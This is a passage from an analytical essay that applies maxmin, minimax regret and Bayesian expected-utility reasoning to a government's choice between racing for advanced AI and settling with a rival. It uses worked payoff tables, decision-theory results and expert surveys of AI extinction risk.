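Mark Beall told a House of Representatives committee in 2025 that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". If Beall (2025) is right, the winnable future does not belong on the list. Settling then involves no regret, and both rules favour it, as long as the share is worth more than a failed race. Beall still wanted the United States to compete. He said it would out-compete China commercially and militarily, but he was open to a narrow dialogue on superintelligence and perhaps a deal, if the two sides could verify it.

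Aschenbrenner's essay also contains an argument that weakens the case for racing with a short lead. He thinks that a state two years ahead could slow down at critical moments to make its systems safe, whereas a state two months ahead would have no margin and would probably race on regardless. Even if it won narrowly, the victory would probably be "pyrrhic", because the struggle would have brought the world close to destroying itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a short lead reduces the value of winning from 100 to 70 and the value of failing from 10 to 0, while a settlement is worth 50 whatever the lead. The midpoint of the racing payoffs falls from 55 to 35, and the largest regret becomes 50 from racing and 20 from settling. Minimax regret then favours racing for a state that is well ahead and settling for one that is barely ahead.

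## The case for using probabilities instead of either rule

In the example of the short lead, the lead affected the decision only through the payoffs, because minimax regret uses nothing else. But the most obvious effect of a shorter lead is a lower chance of winning. If a government learned that its rival had secretly drawn level, but still valued winning, failing and settling as before, its choice would stay the same under both plain maxmin and plain minimax regret.

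Bayesians regard this as a serious defect. As Giocoli sums up their position, a rational chooser assigns probabilities to whatever it does not know, revises them by Bayes's rule when information arrives, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a government puts the chance of a winnable race at 40 per cent. Racing in the running example then has an expected payoff of 46, so the government chooses the alternative, which has a payoff of 50. It then receives an intelligence report that is twice as likely to appear if the race is winnable as if it is not. Bayes's rule doubles the odds from 2:3 to 4:3, which raises the chance to 57 per cent and the expected payoff of racing to about 61, so the government should race.

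### Why a coherent chooser needs probabilities

Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. They need not write the probabilities down, or even be aware of having them.

A government that does not choose this way can accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen: the state wins the race, its rival wins, or nobody keeps control of the technology. The government considers three research programmes separately. Each gains 10 in a different one of these futures and loses 9 in the other two, and rejecting a programme yields 0. Under minimax regret, the government starts all three, because starting a programme risks a regret of 9 and rejecting it risks a regret of 10. Only one can pay off, so the government is certain to lose 8 in total. A government maximising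 expected payoff would start a programme only if the future in which it pays off had a probability above 9/19, or about 47 per cent. It would never start all three, because the three probabilities sum to 1 and cannot all be that high.

Maxmin makes the opposite mistake. If each programme lost 4 instead of 9, the three together would be certain to gain 2, but maxmin would reject them individually because each one's worst result is negative.

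A defender of either rule can answer that the government should have considered the programmes together. That solves the problem here, since neither rule would then choose a certain loss or refuse a certain gain. But it requires a government to treat all its related decisions as one, and different ministries usually make them at different times. Ministries that maximise expected payoff can decide separately and still avoid this problem, provided they all use the same probabilities.

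Anderson and Zachary note that Savage's original version of the theorem requires infinitely many futures, and that many later versions require the chooser to have preferences among lotteries over actions. They think some of these assumptions are less likely to hold in infrastructure planning, and they probably fit a government's AI policy no better. Anderson and Zachary still conclude that any rule that implies no probabilities will sometimes break an axiom that seems appropriate for rational decisions. They also prove that a regret rule that respects the independence of irrelevant alternatives (so that a third option cannot change the ranking of two others) amounts to minimising expected cost under some probabilities.

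A more important limit is that coherence does not determine which probabilities a state should have. Two states can be equally coherent even if one puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent and the other at 10 per cent.

### Savage's change of mind

Savage was not initially opposed to minimax rules. In the second half of his 1954 book, he set out to use personal probability, meaning a person's degree of belief, to justify the standard methods of frequentist statistics, which treats probability as long-run frequency. In one chapter, he tried to reinterpret minimax as a rule for group decisions.

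In a preface to the 1972 edition, dated June 1971, Savage admitted that the attempt had failed. The book had promised a justification, but for one method after another, he wrote, it "reluctantly admits that justification has not been found". He listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices", which he thought could succeed only by accident and approximately.

Savage's judgement carries some weight because he had invented one of the rules, but his reason matters more. He had come to think that studying admissibility (ruling out dominated options) leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. He added that he did not mean "inexorably" with mathematical finality and that his views were controversial. Wald had used the same mathematics without drawing that conclusion. According to Giocoli, Wald introduced hypothetical probabilities because they helped him prove theorems,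 and he explicitly rejected Bayesianism as a philosophy of probability.

### The probabilities each rule mimics

If Savage is right, it is reasonable to ask what probabilities a follower of each rule would have to hold. Let p be the chance that the race is winnable. Racing has the higher expected payoff when

pw + (1 − p)f > s, or p > (s − f)/(w − f).

In the running example, the right-hand side is again 44 per cent. One can therefore find a state's implied probability by raising the offered share until the state is just willing to settle, then putting that share into the formula.

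A maxmin chooser accepts any share above f, and so acts as if the chance of a winnable race were zero. A minimax regret chooser acts as if it were one half, as the midpoint test showed. The table keeps the payoffs at 100 for a won race and 10 for a failed one, and compares the two rules with two people who maximise expected payoff, one who puts the chance at 30 per cent and one who puts it at 70 per cent.

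| Value of the settlement | Chance above which racing has the higher expected payoff | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Expected payoff at 30 per cent | Expected payoff at 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 per cent | Settle | Race | Race | Race |
| 35 | 28 per cent | Settle | Race | Race | Race |
| 50 | 44 per cent | Settle | Race | Settle | Race |
| 60 | 56 per cent | Settle | Settle | Settle | Race |

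Minimax regret favours racing in more cases than someone who puts the probability at 30 per cent would, and in fewer than someone who puts it at 70 per cent. Bayesians object that the rule's implied probability of one half is not based on any evidence. Few analysts who had studied the rivals' chips, talent and security would arrive at exactly 50 per cent, and any who did should revise that estimate after the next intelligence report.

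With more options and futures, there may be no set of probabilities that would make a minimax choice the best one. Anderson and Zachary show this in an example with three options and three futures. The figures are costs, so lower is better.

| Option | Cost in future A | Cost in future B | Cost in future C | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

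The lowest cost in each future is 0, so each cost is also a regret, and both minimax rules choose x. Anderson and Zachary prove by comparing inequalities that no probabilities make x the option with the lowest expected cost. A quicker proof is to compare x with tossing a fair coin to choose between y and z. The coin toss has an expected cost of 2.5 in futures A and B and 1 in future C, which is lower than the cost of x in each. So whatever the probabilities, y or z has a lower expected cost than x.

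This answers the charge that minimax regret is only a disguised assumption of equal probabilities, but it does little to support the rule. A critic could dispute an implied chance of one half, whereas x makes sense only to someone who refuses both to hold probabilities and to toss a coin. A minimax regret chooser who allowed the coin would flip between y and z, which matches equal chances of futures A and B. For a government, a compromise like x might still be easier to defend in public than a coin toss.

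### A 15 per cent risk of catastrophe

The running example gives every kind of failure the same payoff of 10. Probabilities become more useful when one kind of failure is far worse than the others but also less likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* distinguishes between a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe that is ruinous for everyone, and assumes that a state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

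Suppose that a race has a 60 per cent chance of success if no catastrophe occurs, and that won and failed races are worth 100 and 10 as before. If c is the payoff of a catastrophe, the expected payoff of racing is

0.85 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10) + 0.15c = 54.4 + 0.15c.

If the value of a catastrophe, c, is 0, racing scores 54.4 and settling scores 50. If c is −100, racing scores 39.4 and the state should settle. The two options are equal when c is about −29. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* measures the cost of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win, and the cost can be larger. Anyone who thinks human extinction is worse than victory is good would set c below −100, which makes settling clearly better.

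Maxmin and minimax regret also favour settling when c is −100, but they would do so at any level of risk. The worst payoff from racing is −100 and its largest regret is 150, whether the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent or 0.15 per cent. At 0.15 per cent, the expected payoff of racing is almost 64, and a Bayesian would race. A state that takes ordinary security risks every year would find it hard to explain why this one should decide its choice, however small the risk became.

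The calculation assumes that settling carries no risk, which favours settling. If a settlement also left a 10 per cent chance of the same catastrophe, for instance through a rogue laboratory, it would be worth 35, and racing, at 39.4, would again be the better choice. A Bayesian therefore needs to estimate the risk of each option, and the difference between the two estimates matters more than either one alone.

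### How far the experts disagree

An obvious objection to using probabilities is that nobody knows the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* puts the tail risk at 15 per cent, but the surveys behind that figure measure something slightly different. The paper reports that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent, while between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers give at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters of comparable size. It also warns that the surveys are subject to significant model uncertainty.

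The largest of these surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kauk (2026) reanalysed their estimates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 0 and 70 per cent.

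Part of the spread comes from differences in the questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey worded the extinction question in three ways, and the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording. Estimates also depend on the outcome and the assumed pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid.

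But people also disagree when asked the same question. *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, published by the Swedish news service Omni in November 2026, describes a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk between 60 and 80 per cent, others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to make any estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of doom from 10–20 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy, though it notes that many experts give no time frame and that they mean different things by "doom".

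Argument has done little to narrow these differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which structured debate between sceptics and concerned experts closed about 1 percentage point of a roughly 20-point gap. New evidence could do more, but some of it is secret. In November 2026 the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, and several safety researchers gave much more alarming forecasts than before. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders could not judge how far to revise their own estimates.

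Asking an AI system would probably not help a government avoid the dispute. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10 per cent, with far less spread than among the researchers. That agreement is poor evidence about the risk because, as Kauk points out, the answers probably reflect published human estimates in the models' training data. The typical estimate also tended to rise with the model's price, from 7 per cent at the lowest prices to 13.2 per cent at the highest.

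A defender of maxmin or minimax regret would say that the risk of extinction from AI is deeply uncertain. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that extinction claims can't be proved or disproved. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported. A Bayesian would see no contradiction there, because a probability describes how uncertain someone is, and a person can be very uncertain and still prefer some bets to others.

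### When the disagreement matters

The Bayesian's better answer is that a government only needs to know which side of a threshold the risk falls on, not the exact figure. If r is the chance of catastrophe from racing, c is the value of a catastrophe, and the rest of the example stays the same, racing beats settling when 64(1 − r) + rc is greater than 50. The table gives the threshold for three values of c and compares it with the median and mean of the researchers' answers. Those answers concern AI in general rather than one state's decision to race, so they are only a rough guide.

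| Payoff of a catastrophe | Risk above which settling is better | Choice at 5 per cent (median) | Choice at 16.2 per cent (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9 per cent | Race | Race |
| −100 | 8.5 per cent | Race | Settle |
| −1,000 | 1.3 per cent | Settle | Settle |

The choice between the median and the mean changes the recommendation only in the middle row. Someone who accepts either figure should race if a catastrophe is no worse than 0 and settle if it is as bad as −1,000. In the middle row, even the choice of language model would matter, because 7 per cent is below the threshold and 13.2 per cent is above it.

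One reason to prefer the mean in this calculation is that expected payoff changes linearly with the risk, so a government that trusted every researcher equally would get the same result by averaging the expected payoffs implied by their estimates as by using their average estimate. The median does not reflect how high the highest estimates are. But equal trust is itself a judgement, and it gives a researcher who answered 70 per cent fourteen times the influence on the average of one who answered 5 per cent.

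A government that cannot defend a single estimate of the risk of catastrophe from racing could still use a range. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −100 and the government thinks the risk lies between zero and an upper limit, r. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of maxmin favours settling once r passes 8.5 per cent. Under minimax regret with a range, the highest expected regret is 30 from settling, when the risk is zero, and 16 + 134r from racing, when the risk is r, so this rule favours settling once r passes 10.4 per cent. The two rules disagree only if r falls between those figures. In this example, a government would learn more by asking whether it can rule out a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe than by debating which rule to adopt.

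## How the answer changes with the options on the list

The comparisons so far have mostly included only two options, racing and settling. A real government would have more options, which might include a temporary pause, a crash programme or an attempt to sabotage the rival. Under minimax regret, adding these options can change whether the state races or settles, even if it never adopts any of them. If a new option does better than all the others in some future, the regret of every other option in that future rises. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) therefore defines the regret of an act only relative to a menu of options.

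Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, a government that prefers settling to racing may adopt a third plan when one is added to the list, but it may not switch to racing. Maxmin meets the condition because an option's worst payoff doesn't depend on what else is on the list. Maximizing expected payoff meets it for a similar reason.

### Two plans that nobody adopts

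Suppose officials add to the running example a plan to sabotage the rival's data centres. If the race is winnable, sabotage has a payoff of 0, because retaliation wipes out the lead the state would have had. If the race fails, sabotage has a payoff of 80, because it stops the rival from developing advanced AI first.

| Option | Payoff if the race is winnable | Payoff if the race fails | Largest regret without sabotage | Largest regret with sabotage |
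|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Settle | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Sabotage | 0 | 80 | – | 100 |

Without the sabotage plan, minimax regret favours racing. With it, the rule favours settling, and the government rejects the sabotage plan itself because the plan's largest regret is 100. The payoffs of racing and settling stay the same, but the plan raises the best payoff in the failing future from 50 to 80, which adds 30 to the regret of both options there. This raises the largest regret of racing, which was already in that future, but not the largest regret of settling, which is in the winnable future.

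Adding a crash programme, which puts every resource into the race and skips most safety checks, has the opposite effect. If the settlement is worth 60, minimax regret favours settling over racing before the programme is added. The programme's payoff is 130 if the race is winnable and −50 if it fails.

| Option | Payoff if the race is winnable | Payoff if the race fails | Largest regret without the crash programme | Largest regret with it |
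|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Settle | 60 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Crash programme | 130 | −50 | – | 110 |

Minimax regret now favours racing, and again the government does not adopt the plan that changed the result. Maxmin favours settling in all four cases.

The extra options affect the ranking of racing and settling only through the best payoff in each future. Let B₁ be the best payoff that any listed option gives if the race is winnable, and B₂ the best if it fails. Racing then has regrets of B₁ − w and B₂ − f, and settling has regrets of B₁ − s and B₂ − s. Since w is larger than s and s is larger than f, the comparison comes down to one regret from each option, and racing ranks higher when

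B₁ − s > B₂ − f.

With only two options on the list, B₁ is w and B₂ is s, which gives the midpoint test again. In the running example, adding a third option reverses the ranking of the first two if its payoff in the failing future is above 60. When the settlement is worth 60, adding a crash programme reverses the ranking if the programme's payoff in the winnable future is above 110, a tenth more than an ordinary victory. Its payoff in the failing future makes no difference to the ranking, so adding a plan that everybody considers disastrous can still reverse it.

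Minimax regret also matches the choice based on equal probabilities when racing and settling are the only options, but the match can fail when others are added. With sabotage on the list, settling has the highest expected payoff only if that chance lies between 37.5 and 44.4 per cent. With the crash programme on the list, and a settlement worth 60, racing has the highest expected payoff only between 55.6 and 66.7 per cent. Someone who follows minimax regret therefore appears to change their mind about the odds because another plan was proposed. Lim and Park's *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) makes the general point that a Bayesian's probabilities describe beliefs and stay the same from one problem to the next, whereas the probabilities that would justify a minimax choice depend on the available options.

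A range of probabilities limits the effect without removing it. When the advisers put the chance of a winnable race between 30 and 60 per cent, minimax regret favours racing, because its highest expected regret is 28, against 30 for settling. Adding the sabotage plan raises these figures to 49 and 42, so the rule favours settling. If the range is 50 to 60 per cent, the rule favours racing with or without the sabotage plan. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) has a similar case, in which a player with a range of probabilities is indifferent between three actions but strictly prefers one of the remaining two when the third becomes unavailable.

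At any single probability, an extra option adds the same amount to the expected regret of racing and of settling, so it cannot change which is lower. Adding an option can therefore reverse the ranking only if racing has the lower expected regret at some probabilities in the range and settling has the lower at others. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, reasons in the other direction, treating violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives in a person's choices as the sign that they find the odds ambiguous.

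Evidence should therefore reduce the problem. Halpern and Leung give each probability distribution a weight that falls as observations count against it, and show that their version of minimax regret approaches maximizing expected payoff as observations accumulate. The result requires many observations from a stable source, like repeated tosses of one coin, but a race for advanced AI may happen only once.

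### A cycle among three plans

Minimax regret can also rank options in a circle. Suppose a state can settle, race or follow a mixed plan that combines a loose agreement with continued racing in some areas. It faces three possible futures. In the first, neither side can win outright and the rival keeps to a loose agreement. In the second, the race is winnable. In the third, neither side can win outright and the rival cheats on a loose agreement.

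| Option | No winner, rival keeps its word | Race is winnable | No winner, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Race | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Mixed plan | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the mixed plan and racing are the only options, the best payoffs are 3, 4 and 1. The mixed plan has a largest regret of 1 and racing has 2, so minimax regret favors the mixed plan. Between racing and settling, it favors racing, because settling has a regret of 2 when the race is winnable and racing's regret never exceeds 1. Between settling and the mixed plan, it favors settling, because the mixed plan has a regret of 2 if the rival cheats. With all three options on the list, each has a largest regret of 2, so they tie.

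If a government uses minimax regret to compare the plans two at a time, the plan considered last always wins, so whoever sets the order of comparison decides the outcome. If the government compares racing with settling and then compares the winner with the mixed plan, it ends with the mixed plan. If it starts with the mixed plan and racing, it ends by settling, and if it starts with settling and the mixed plan, it ends by racing. Maxmin ranks settling first, racing second and the mixed plan last, whatever the order of comparison.

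Anderson and Zachary give a cycle of the same kind and attribute it to the failure of independence. Savage thought such cycles were mistakes to correct. He wrote that finding one among his own preferences made him uncomfortable, much as finding a contradiction among his beliefs did.

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Someone who prefers an orange to an apple, a fig to an orange and an apple to a fig will start with an apple, pay a penny for each exchange, and end up with the apple again, three pence poorer. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, replies that this person has no memory and no foresight. Anyone who foresaw the whole series of trades would treat it as one decision and refuse to start. By the same reasoning, a government that knows it has three plans should compare all three together.

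Manski also gives an example in which choices that look circular are sensible. A farmer has three identical fields and must choose between corn and soy in one, soy and fallow in another, and corn and fallow in the third. Per field, corn earns 2 in one future and −1 in the other, soy earns the reverse, and fallow land earns nothing. Both maxmin and minimax regret recommend corn over soy, soy over fallow and fallow over corn (or the same circle reversed). Each option is then used once, and the farmer earns a total of 1 in either future, whereas every other plan risks earning nothing or making a loss. But the farmer makes all three choices and collects the total, while a state can carry out only one of the three AI plans.

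### What each rule gives up

Economists and mathematicians have worked out which general conditions single out each rule. The mathematician Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, began this work in a RAND memorandum, and Puppe and Schlag give a version that shows the trade clearly. They start with six conditions that both rules satisfy:

- The chooser can rank all the options on any one menu, without cycles.
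- The labels on the options and futures do not matter.
- An option that pays more in every future ranks higher.
- A mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.
- Small changes in payoffs do not cause sudden reversals of a firm preference.
- Listing the same future twice changes nothing.

Minimax regret satisfies the condition about cycles because its cycles appear only when the menu changes.

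Independence of irrelevant alternatives and the independence axiom of expected utility also separate the rules. The second concerns outcomes that the choice cannot affect. Suppose a coin toss determines who decides, with the government deciding on heads and an ally on tails. The ally's plan gives the state 0 if the race is winnable and 100 if it fails. Under the axiom, the ally's plan should not influence what the government plans to do on heads, because the government's plan has no effect on tails.

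Averaged over the toss, a plan to race pays 50 if the race is winnable and 55 if it fails, and a plan to settle pays 25 and 75. Maxmin favoured settling without the ally, but now favours racing, whose worst payoff is 50 against 25 for settling. Minimax regret favours racing with or without the ally, because the ally's plan cancels out and the toss only halves the regrets, to 20 for racing and 25 for settling. If the ally's plan paid 30 in both futures, maxmin would still favour settling. Puppe and Schlag show that each rule keeps one condition in full and only a weaker form of the other.

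| Condition | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| A new option does not change the ranking of the others | Always holds | Holds if the new option is not the sole best in any future |
| An outcome that the choice cannot affect does not change the ranking | Holds if that outcome is the same in every future | Always holds |

If the payoffs possible in different futures overlap somewhat, maxmin is the only rule that meets both the six shared conditions and those in its column. Minimax regret is likewise the only rule that meets both the shared conditions and those in its own column. Expected payoff fully meets the conditions in both columns, but it cannot meet all the shared ones. If relabeling the futures must not change the choice, every future must have the same probability, and listing a future twice then doubles its weight.

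The proof for minimax regret uses a device of the statistician Herman Chernoff, which also explains why the menu matters. The device mixes every option equally with an outcome that pays 0 if the race is winnable and 50 if it fails. Racing then pays 50 and 30, and settling pays 25 and 50. Because the best payoff is now 50 in both futures, ranking options by their worst payoff is the same as ranking them by their largest regret. Racing wins because its worst payoff is 30 and settling's is 25. Minimax regret is therefore maxmin after an adjustment that makes the best payoffs equal across futures. An extra option changes that adjustment if and only if it is the sole best in some future.

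Milnor's derivation of minimax regret used a different condition, that adding a constant to every payoff in one future should not change the choice. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call this bonus invariance. Maxmin violates it, as the example of unemployment in the winnable future showed. Stoye's eight conditions for minimax regret include two limited forms of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Anderson and Zachary paraphrase. Under the first, if each option gives the same result in every future, a new option cannot change the decision unless the chooser picks it. Under the second, a new option also cannot change the decision unless picked if, in each future, some existing option is at least as good.

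The limited form gives some protection against weak decoys. Suppose someone adds "race recklessly", with payoffs of 90 and 0, which is worse than ordinary racing in both futures. People often come to favour an option when an obviously inferior version is added, which psychologists call the decoy effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret never produces this effect. An added option can influence minimax regret only if it is the best available in some future. The paper's own rule, which Puppe and Schlag call maximin joy, measures how far each option stays above the worst one available, and is open to decoys. In the running example, it ranks racing and settling equally, because each is the worst option in one future. Adding reckless racing gives ordinary racing a margin of at least 10 in both futures, and the rule then favours racing.

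### Adding an option on purpose

Anderson and Zachary's first lemma shows that if an option is strictly the best in at least one future, someone can add a new option that makes minimax regret select the favoured one. The new option does extremely well in the future where the favoured option is best and very badly in all the others. In that future, every original option now falls far short of the new one, but the favoured option falls short by the least. If the gap is large enough, this future determines the result, and the new option's terrible payoffs elsewhere rule it out. (The gap specified in the proof is too small in some cases, but a larger one always works.) Racing is the best listed option if the race is winnable and settling is the best if the race fails, so supporters of either can use this method.

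Anderson and Zachary study electricity network planning. Every year Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to help decide which reinforcement projects to start. When several firms submit projects, one of them could propose a project only to affect the choice among the others. In one of their examples, a planner can choose any combination of three projects, and the total cost is the sum of the projects' costs, with negative costs representing profits.

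| Scenario | Cost of project X | Cost of project Y | Cost of project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 |

If all three are available, minimax regret selects Y alone, with a largest regret of 2. If Z is not available, it selects X and Y, with a largest regret of 1. Adding Z to the list therefore rules out X, even though the planner never builds Z.

Something similar could happen in AI policy. A laboratory that wanted public money for racing could submit a crash programme that it expected the government to refuse, and an agency that wanted an agreement could submit a sabotage plan. Each would only have to persuade officials that its plan was possible and its one good payoff realistic, not that the plan was wise. Maxmin is safe from this tactic, but a proposer could still influence its result by exaggerating how bad the worst outcome of racing would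 be.

### Whether an option nobody picks should matter

In 1954, Chernoff objected that a rule is unreasonable if it selects one strategy from a list of four but a different one when an undesirable strategy is removed from the list. Manski notes that Chernoff gave no argument beyond this intuition. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who held that conditions of this kind are not enough to judge a rule without looking at the context of the decision. Manski instead asks whether breaking the condition makes the chooser worse off. When minimax regret selects a single option, no other option on the list dominates it, so breaking the condition does not lead to a dominated choice.

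Manski's broader principle is that advice should help people with the choice they face. A farmer deciding what to plant this year gains nothing from being consistent with what they would have planted given different options. Maximum regret also has a natural meaning on this view, because it is the most a choice could fall short of the best option. If a state could have stopped its rival by sabotage but raced and failed, it ended up 70 short of what it could have had, and its citizens might reasonably hold that against it.

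A critic can reasonably reply that the state forgoes sabotage whether it races or settles, so in the failing future it gives up the same 30 either way. It seems odd that, under minimax regret, a shared loss such as unemployment in the earlier example doesn't affect the decision but a shared forgone gain can reverse it.

The principle also assumes that the chooser's situation determines the list of options. That is roughly true for a farmer choosing among three crops, but officials, laboratories and advisers write the list of AI policies. One remedy is to count every feasible option from the start, so that nobody can add one later. This doesn't require a full assessment of every option, because the other options affect the ranking of racing and settling only through B₁ and B₂. A government would need agreed estimates of the best it could achieve if the race is winnable and the best it could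 achieve if the race fails.

It is hard to decide which options count as feasible. If the government would never attack a rival's data centres because it considers this an act of war, the payoff of 80 was not available to it, and the answer goes back to racing. If it has decided only that sabotage is too risky, the 80 belongs in the calculation. Ministers may disagree about which of these is true even if none of them supports sabotage, and the recommendation to race or settle would then depend on that disagreement.

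### Measuring regret from the median

Anderson and Zachary's second lemma rules out an obvious kind of repair. One might hope to keep regrets but combine them differently, for instance by adding their squares instead of taking the largest. In the running example, the regrets are 0 and 40 for racing and 50 and 0 for settling. An extra option that pays 50 + a in the failing future changes them to 0 and 40 + a for racing, and 50 and a for settling. To satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, the ranking must stay the same for every positive a. Under minimax regret, it changes once a passes 10. Under a weighted sum it never changes, because with weights p and 1 − p the two totals are

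(1 − p)(40 + a) and 50p + (1 − p)a,

and the term (1 − p)a appears in both.

Anderson and Zachary prove that a regret-based rule must use a weighted sum of regrets across futures if its ranking of any two options is not to depend on what else is on the list. The proof assumes that there are at least three options and that the rule is continuous and never rewards extra regret. It applies the same shift in one future after another to show that the combinations of regrets that rank equally form parallel flat surfaces. The slope of those surfaces gives the weights, which serve as probabilities. Anyone who wants to use regret without probabilities therefore has to accept that the ranking can depend on which options are listed.

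Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each option's result in a given future with the median result of all the options in that future, instead of the best result. This treats the decision as if critics would later judge it against a typical alternative. One extremely good or bad proposal has little effect on a median, and they show that their first lemma no longer holds with this benchmark. It still holds if the benchmark is the mean, which a large enough payoff can move by any amount.

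On a short list, however, the median does not help. If the only options are racing and settling, the median is halfway between their payoffs, and the rule favours racing in the running example, as minimax regret does. Adding sabotage gives settling the middle payoff in both futures, so its regret is 0 and the rule favours settling. Adding the crash programme instead gives racing the middle payoff in both, so the rule favours racing. With two futures and an odd number of options, none of which dominates another, the same option always has the middle payoff in both futures, because an option that ranks higher in one future must rank lower in the other.

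Someone who wanted the state to settle would then have an easier task, because the sabotage plan would need a payoff of only just over 50 in the failing future, rather than more than 60 as under ordinary minimax regret. The median gives better protection on a long list, where one extra option moves the benchmark only a short way towards a neighbouring payoff. A government with a dozen serious AI policies to choose from might benefit from using the median, but the choice between racing and settling usually comes with only a few alternatives.

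### Racing with part of the effort

So far the state has had to adopt one plan completely. Suppose instead that it can put a share x of its effort into racing and the rest into a settlement, and that payoffs are linear, so that half a race and half a settlement pay the average of the two. If the race is winnable, the state gets 50 + 50x and its regret is 50(1 − x). If the race fails, it gets 50 − 40x and its regret is 40x. Increasing x reduces one regret and raises the other, so the largest regret is smallest when they are equal:

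50(1 − x) = 40x, or x = 5/9.

Under minimax regret, the government therefore puts 56 per cent of its effort into racing, and its largest regret is 22.2 instead of the 40 from racing outright. These figures match those for a government that races with probability 5/9, but here the government divides its effort instead of choosing at random. Under maxmin, it again puts nothing into racing.

In general, the share is (w − s)/(w − f), so it falls steadily as the settlement improves, instead of jumping from 1 to 0 at the midpoint. In the table, a won race is always worth 100 and a failed one 10.

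| Value of the settlement | Share of effort in racing under minimax regret | Largest regret | Share under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89 per cent | 8.9 | None |
| 35 | 72 per cent | 18.1 | None |
| 50 | 56 per cent | 22.2 | None |
| 60 | 44 per cent | 22.2 | None |
| 80 | 22 per cent | 15.6 | None |

A government maximising expected payoff would also go to one extreme or the other, and would split its effort only if the two options had exactly equal expected payoffs. A government using minimax regret would split its effort because either extreme risks a large mistake.

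The extra options now shift the balance instead of reversing the decision. Adding the sabotage plan lowers the racing share from 5/9 to 2/9 and raises the largest regret to 38.9. As the value of sabotage in the failing future rises from 50 to 90, each 9-unit increase moves another tenth of the state's effort from racing to settling. A proposer can therefore still influence the decision, but a small exaggeration has only a small effect.

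Manski found the same pattern in public health and social policy. Suppose a planner must assign one of two treatments to each member of a large population of similar people, without knowing which treatment is better. Minimax regret always gives some people one treatment and the rest the other. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2009) extends this result to a large class of planning problems. A book chapter of the same title (Manski, 2025) considers the objection that people in the same situation should receive the same treatment. That objection has little force when applied to racing, since a state that divides its effort does not treat similar citizens differently.

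A more serious problem is that Manski's *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* assumes individualistic treatment, meaning that each person's result depends only on their own treatment. A race and a settlement do affect each other, because the share depends on both sides holding back. If the rival withdraws the whole share when it sees any racing, the 5/9 plan yields 55.6 if the race is winnable and 5.6 if it fails, which is worse than racing outright in both cases. The plan has a smaller maximum regret than racing only if the state keeps more than a fifth of the part of the share that the plan counts on.

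Putting part of a state's effort into racing might not bring part of the benefit either. If finishing first takes a full effort, a state that puts in 5/9 never wins and gets 27.8 in both futures, less than the 50 from settling. Holding back might not limit the damage from failure either. If a failed race means losing control of an advanced system, a smaller programme could do as much damage as a larger one. If the payoff in the failing future is 10 whatever the share, the regret there is 40 for any amount of racing, and the state gains nothing by holding back part of its effort.

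A state may be able to diversify across several projects even when they come only in whole units. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects, each of which costs 3 in one scenario if the planner does it and 4 in the other if the planner does not. Each project is worth doing on its own under both minimax rules. But when the planner considers them together, doing neither risks a cost of 8, doing both risks 6 and doing one risks 4, so the planner should do exactly one. A government might similarly fund one large racing programme instead of two, but for the purposes of a settlement it would still be racing.

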